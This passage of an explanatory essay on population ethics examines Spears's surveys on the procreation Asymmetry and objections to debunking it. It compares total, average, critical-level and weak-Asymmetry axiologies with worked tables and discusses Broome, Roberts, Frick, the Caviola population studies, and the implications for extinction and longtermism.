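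Spears considers population ethics a clear example of an unfamiliar problem, especially for policies that affect the size of the human population or the risk of extinction. If Greene's rule applies, it offers a principled reason to give up the Asymmetry. Spears does not assert that it applies, and he says researchers would need considerably more evidence before claiming to understand people's intuitions about population.

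However, the surveys asked whether a couple should have a third child, not about extinction or world population, and people have always made decisions about having children. A defender of Greene's rule could answer that nobody has learned from this experience whether it is a loss when a child who would have been happy is never born, and that real parents, unlike the couple in the story, never know in advance how a child's life will go. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a problem can be unfamiliar even when people face it constantly, so critics will want to know how to recognize a familiar one.

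The philosopher Selim Berker raised a more basic objection to Greene's earlier work in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that knowing which mental process produced a judgment does not show that the judgment is wrong. One would also have to show that the process responds to something morally irrelevant, and deciding what is irrelevant takes moral judgment, not psychology. In the case of the Asymmetry, the two sides disagree about whether it matters that a happy child who is never created does not exist to miss out on anything, and people's scores on a puzzle cannot settle that disagreement. Greene's appeal to unfamiliarity is partly a way around the objection, because one can doubt an untrained judgment without first deciding that it is false.

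Guy Kahane questions whether deliberate thinking favours any particular moral theory. In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), he points out that researchers often compared strongly counterintuitive utilitarian judgments with intuitive opposing ones. People might deliberate more before giving any counterintuitive answer, utilitarian or not. If so, signs of effort in someone who rejects the Asymmetry would show only that they found it intuitive, and someone who had to be persuaded to accept it would show the same signs.

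Greene's rule also casts doubt on judgments other than the Asymmetry. Spears expected people to count a child's misery automatically, so the rule would seem to apply to the judgment that misery is a reason not to create someone, which almost everyone accepts. It would also apply to Chappell's verdict about the apple and the distant colony, a quick reaction to a case that nobody has ever faced. Spears could reply that these judgments survive reflection. But then the Asymmetry is in doubt only if it does not survive reflection, and the evidence for that is weak.

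Reflection might also change people's views of the principles that Spears prefers to the Asymmetry. These include the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and anonymity, that it does not matter which people are well off. In his 2022 reply, Spears says that robust intuitions support these principles, but he bases this on informal experience with population experts and a guess that careful experiments would show the same. People may have plenty of practice applying such principles to a fixed group, but they have much less practice with choices that determine who will exist.

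Spears has other grounds for the principles, however. He says that strong arguments support them, that they fit together, and that the Asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of them. Those conflicts would remain even if everyone who believes in the Asymmetry had reached it after years of careful thought.

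## What the findings imply for population axiologies and longtermist arguments

About three in four people in Spears's first study counted a happy child's life in favour of having the child. The total view, on which every life worth living makes the world better, would lead people to this answer, but so would several axiologies that conflict with it.

### Axiologies that fit the both-count answer

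The total view adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, where zero marks a life on the border between worth living and not. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level view, which Bykvist (2007) describes, subtracts a fixed level from each person's well-being before adding, so creating someone exactly at that level leaves the world as good as before. Classical total utilitarians set the level at zero, while Broome sets it higher.

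The weak Asymmetry also has a simple formula. Let P be the total well-being in all the good lives and M the amount of negative well-being in all the bad ones. The total view ranks populations by P − M. A weak Asymmetry ranks them by P − kM, where k is greater than 1. If k is 3, it takes three people at +5 to make up for one at −5.

The table applies these formulas to ten people who all have a well-being of 5, and then adds one person. The values c = 4 and k = 3 are only examples.

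| View | Value of a population | Ten people at 5 | Add one at 8 | Add one at 3 | Add one at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | w₁ + … + wₙ | 50 | 58 | 53 | 45 |
| Average | (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n | 5 | 5.27 | 4.82 | 4.09 |
| Critical-level (c = 4) | (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) | 10 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Weak Asymmetry (k = 3) | P − kM | 50 | 58 | 53 | 35 |

On all four views, adding the person at 8 makes things better and adding the person at −5 makes things worse, so someone who held any of them could give the both-count answer. The views disagree about the person at 3, whose life is worth living but not especially good. On the average view, adding someone at w to n people whose average is a changes the average by (w − a)/(n + 1), so adding a happy person who is less happy than average makes the world worse.

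Spears does not claim that his results distinguish the total view from critical-level views. He uses "utilitarian" broadly, to cover both of these and others, including prioritarianism, on which benefits to the worse off matter more. The ladder in Study 2 cannot separate these views. The share of people who counted a life in favour rose with each step, but that would happen if everyone held the total view and disagreed about where a life becomes worth living, or if everyone held a critical-level view and disagreed about the critical level.

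Each view also has implications that many people find hard to accept. On the total view, 200,000 people at welfare level 1 are better than 1,000 people at level 100, an example of the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical level of 4 avoids that conclusion but makes it better to add one miserable person at −5 (a loss of 9) than ten people at 3 (a loss of 10). The weak Asymmetry also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, because it treats good lives the same way the total view does.

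### Broome's argument against neutrality

The strict Asymmetry is missing from the table because it is hard to turn into a formula. Dropping P and ranking populations by misery alone would imply that raising a living person's welfare from 3 to 8 is no improvement. Defenders of the value version want happiness to matter for people who exist, but not to be a reason to add people.

In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome argues that a single ranking can have at most one neutral level of well-being, if "neutral" means that adding someone at that level is exactly as good as adding nobody. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at level 5, or the same child at level 8, with everyone else equally well off in each case. If both levels were neutral, having the child at level 5 would be as good as having the child at level 8. But level 8 is better for the child and worse for nobody,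 so the two levels cannot both be neutral. Adding someone above the neutral level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse, as a critical-level view implies.

In *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000), Broome suggests that the single neutral level may be very vague. Adding a life within a wide range of wellbeing levels would then be neither definitely good nor definitely bad. This comes close to the original intuition, but Broome thinks its implications for cost-benefit analysis are not credible.

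Another response is that adding the child is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, but not equally good either. Broome considers this in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, using Sartre's example of a student who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Neither choice seems better, but they are not exactly equal, because slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. On this view, adding the child at either level can be neutral even though level 8 is better than level 5.

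The difficulty then returns in another form. Suppose a man has a wellbeing of 10. Adding a woman at 4 is supposed to be neutral, so the result (10 and 4) is not worse than the man alone. Most people would say that having both at 8 is better than 10 and 4, because the total is higher and the two are equal. It follows that 8 and 8 is not worse than the man alone at 10. Yet he has lost 2, and the only other change is the addition of the woman, which is supposed to be neutral. A loss combined with a neutral change should make things worse overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up harms to other people. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) answers his criticisms and suggests that neutrality is defensible when correctly interpreted.

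Broome argues against neutrality as a claim about which outcomes are better, but he allows that it may be defensible as a claim about what people ought to do. Since Spears asked about reasons, someone could accept Broome's whole argument and still hold the strict Asymmetry that the surveys tested. They would need to explain how an outcome can be better without giving anyone a reason to bring it about.

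### Letting the available options matter

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) accepts that Broome refutes unrestricted neutrality. She limits neutrality to cases in which no other outcome would be better for the added people. If a couple can have either no child or a child at wellbeing level 5, the two outcomes are equally good. If they could also have the child at level 8, having it at 8 is as good as having no child, and having it at 5 is worse than both. This avoids Broome's contradiction because having the child at 5 is no longer neutral once level 8 is possible.

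Spears points out that both Roberts's earlier account and Frick's require giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. If tea is better than coffee, it should still be better when the café also sells juice. The principle is less obvious in the couple's case, because parents who have a child with a life at 5 deprive it of something if they could have given the same child a life at 8, but not if 5 was the best possible.

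Frick reaches a similar position from the idea that people's reasons to make someone happy are conditional on that person's existence. On this view, a parent has a reason to ensure that any child they have is happy, and can satisfy it by having a happy child or no child. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sets out several complete theories of the Asymmetry that also cover choices with uncertain results. He has to address the possibility that "ought to choose one option over another" is not transitive, which the case of the man and the woman illustrates. If there is no reason to create the woman, one ought to choose the man alone at 10 over both at 8, and both at 8 over him at 10 and her at 4. But there is no obligation to choose the man alone at 10 over him at 10 and her at 4, since nobody in the second outcome has a complaint.

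Letting a third option matter can also have unwelcome results. Campbell and Kaczmarek show this for theories that make an act's permissibility depend on whether the agent performs it. Their example is Wilma, who has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She can have a child anyway, or first undergo a cure that would leave her much worse off.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma's well-being | Her child's well-being |
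|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | (no child) |
| Child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Child after the cure | 2 | 10 |

On the simplest of these theories, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better for the people who actually exist. If Wilma has no child, only she exists, and she would have been better off with a miserable child, so she has acted wrongly. If she has the miserable child, the two of them have 11 between them when they could have had 12, so this is also wrong. Her only permissible option is to take the cure and have a happy child, which makes her 8 worse off. The theory is meant to explain why nobody has to create happy people, but here it requires Wilma to create one. If she didn't have the option of having a miserable child, she could permissibly stay childless.

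This objection does not refute every account that considers the available options. Campbell and Kaczmarek say that some rival theories, including those on which people should minimize harm, still capture the core of the Asymmetry but face other problems.

### Can well-supported axioms settle the matter?

In his reply to Aaron, Spears argues that "a squishy intuition alone" is too weak to overturn the basic principles that economists and philosophers use to rank outcomes and risky choices. Besides Pareto and anonymity, he lists four. Rationality requires a complete and transitive ranking. Under stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it offers a better chance of reaching every level of value. Under non-antiegalitarianism, an unequal population cannot be ranked above an equal one of the same size with more total well-being. The last principle is that adding a life does not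 always make matters worse.

Spears has a strong case against the value version if it treats adding a person as exactly as good as not adding them. Broome's argument against that view needs little more than Pareto and transitivity, and it would be just as sound if 85% of people had the intuition. The surveys matter only to someone considering giving up one of those principles, because they weaken one motive for doing so.

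However, the weak Asymmetry satisfies all six principles. The formula P − kM gives every population a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The value doesn't depend on who has which level of well-being, and raising anyone's level increases it. Because improvements below zero count for more than improvements above it, greater inequality alone never increases the value. Adding a happy person makes things better. Comparing risky choices by their expected values respects stochastic dominance. Spears wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to express a quantitative Asymmetry in a rational social welfare function, but this formula appears to do so. His axioms are therefore compatible with something close to the view that McMahan and Chappell were willing to accept.

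The axioms also have less force against Roberts and Frick. Spears acknowledges that Roberts's account gives a complete and transitive ranking of the options in each choice. To use the axioms against it, Spears would have to insist on one ranking for all choices, and he has no survey evidence that people accept this requirement when they decide whether to create someone.

Disagreement alone also cannot disqualify the Asymmetry. In Study 2, only about half of the respondents counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child, so people are divided on the opposite intuition too. Spears can still defend the axioms on his other grounds, which are better than popularity, but the survey results then matter less to his case.

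### How people judge whole populations

An axiology ranks worlds as better or worse. Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to compare worlds in this way, whereas Spears asked what counts as a reason for one couple. In Study 2a, participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how much better or worse adding one person would make it. In Study 2b, other participants did the same for an empty world or a world of 10 billion. The added person was either happy (+100 on a scale of well-being) or unhappy (−100). The table gives the mean answers on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning "equally good".

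| Existing population | Add a happy person | Add a neutral person | Add an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| None (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, people thought adding a happy person was good and adding an unhappy person was about equally bad. This conflicts with the value version of the Asymmetry and with the intuition of neutrality. The results still hint at a weak Asymmetry, because people slightly liked adding even the neutral person. In Study 2a, the happy person scored 0.83 above the neutral one and the unhappy person scored 1.15 below, and both parts of Study 2b show a gap in the same direction. But Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for the neutral ratings.

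People gave misery more weight when they judged a world as a whole. In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each feeling either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so Study 1c used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average fell to 62%.

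If these answers came from the formula P − kM, the first would imply a k of about 3.1 (76 divided by 24, before rounding) and the second about 1.6. But respondents' answers varied a lot around the average. The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, which is what someone who weighed happiness and misery equally would say.

Study 1b gives a stronger reason not to treat these figures as measurements of k. Some participants considered extreme happiness, rated 100 on the study's scale, and very mild unhappiness, rated 1. The total view requires only about 1% of people to be happy in this case, but participants wanted 62%, which implies a k of about 160. When the happiness was mild and the misery extreme, the total view requires 99%, but participants wanted 82%. That implies a k of about 0.05, as if happiness mattered far more than misery. Participants were evidently responding to the share of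 happy people as well as to how happy they were, so no single value of k describes their answers.

The wording may also have affected the answers. In evaluations that Reinstein summarizes for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, Stijn Bruers points out that participants were asked what would make the world "overall positive". He suggests asking other people what would make it overall negative. If they said at least 76% of people would have to be unhappy, the two sets of answers together would show caution about calling a mixed world good or bad rather than a greater concern for misery.

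Bruers also has only "weak confidence" in the main result of Studies 2a and 2b. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose from, and thinks people may favour the Asymmetry more when it helps them avoid something like the Repugnant Conclusion. If he is right, ordinary judgments violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Roberts's and Frick's theories do.

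Study 3a used much larger populations. Participants compared two equally happy civilizations, one ten times the size of the other. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (a mean of 5.12, where 4 means no preference), but one billion to 10 billion (3.71). For unhappy civilizations, the preference for fewer people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Participants probably disliked enormous populations, even though the instructions ruled out crowding and shortages. Their preferences changed in nearly the same way when everyone's life was neutral (from 4.65 to 3.48), so the reversal does not show that people stop caring about happiness.

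The results of an earlier survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, are closer to the Asymmetry. Only 35% of participants ranked a larger population with good lives above a smaller one, and 46% did so when the lives were excellent. When the lives were bad, 69% ranked the smaller population above the larger one. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, which would make extra good lives look worse. One of the researchers, in a comment on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the newer studies, advises against basing policy on such answers because most people have never considered the questions and framing affects their responses.

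### Why it matters for preventing extinction

Suppose that if humanity survives, 100 billion more people will live, 95 billion of them at +5 and 5 billion at −5. The good lives add up to 475 billion and the bad ones to −25 billion.

| How to value the future lives | Result |
|---|---|
| Total view | +450 billion |
| Weak Asymmetry, k = 3 | +400 billion |
| Weak Asymmetry, k = 19 | 0 |
| Good lives count for nothing | −25 billion |
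| Critical level of 4 | +50 billion |
| Critical level of 5 | −50 billion |

Under the weak Asymmetry, this future is still worth having unless bad lives get more than 19 times the weight of equally good ones (k > 19). That threshold would fall to 1.9 if the bad lives were at −50 instead of −5. The critical level matters too. A person with a critical level of 5 would agree with most of Spears's respondents that an especially happy child's happiness is a reason to have the child, and still think this future worse than none.

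If good lives count for nothing, the future in the example is bad, and some philosophers have argued that the Asymmetry therefore favours extinction. Frick and the philosopher Jacob Nebel dispute this. One possible reply extends McMahan's idea that the good in a life can cancel the bad in it without being a reason to create anyone. If happiness could also cancel misery in other people's lives, 25 billion of the good lives would cancel the bad ones and the remaining 450 billion would count for nothing, leaving the future neutral. But it is harder to accept that a person's joy makes up for someone else's agony than that it makes up for their own bad days.

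Even a neutral verdict on creating happy people would remove a central reason for preventing extinction, though the deaths of everyone alive at the time would still be a reason to prevent it. Broome observes that many people who find neutrality intuitive also think extinction would be very bad. These two intuitions conflict if extinction is so bad because future people would never exist.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) base their argument about extinction on the total view and assume that future lives will be clearly good on average. The lowest of their three estimates is 100 trillion future people, which would make reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point worth as much as saving a million lives. They acknowledge that on views where we have no reason to create a life just because it would be good, extinction tends to be only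 modestly bad or neutral, and perhaps even good if the view includes the Asymmetry.

They do not rest longtermism on extinction alone, however. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper says the wider case survives because there are other ways to affect the far future. One is to improve the lives of people who will exist in large numbers anyway, for instance by preventing a lasting dictatorship. Someone who holds the strict Asymmetry can support this when it prevents misery. Reducing the number of people at −5 from five billion to one billion, with everyone else at +5, would make the future better on every view in the table. Raising the good lives from +5 to +8 is harder to support. A policy with such large effects would probably also change who is born, and someone who sees no reason to create happy people may also see no reason to create a happier group instead of a happy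 one.
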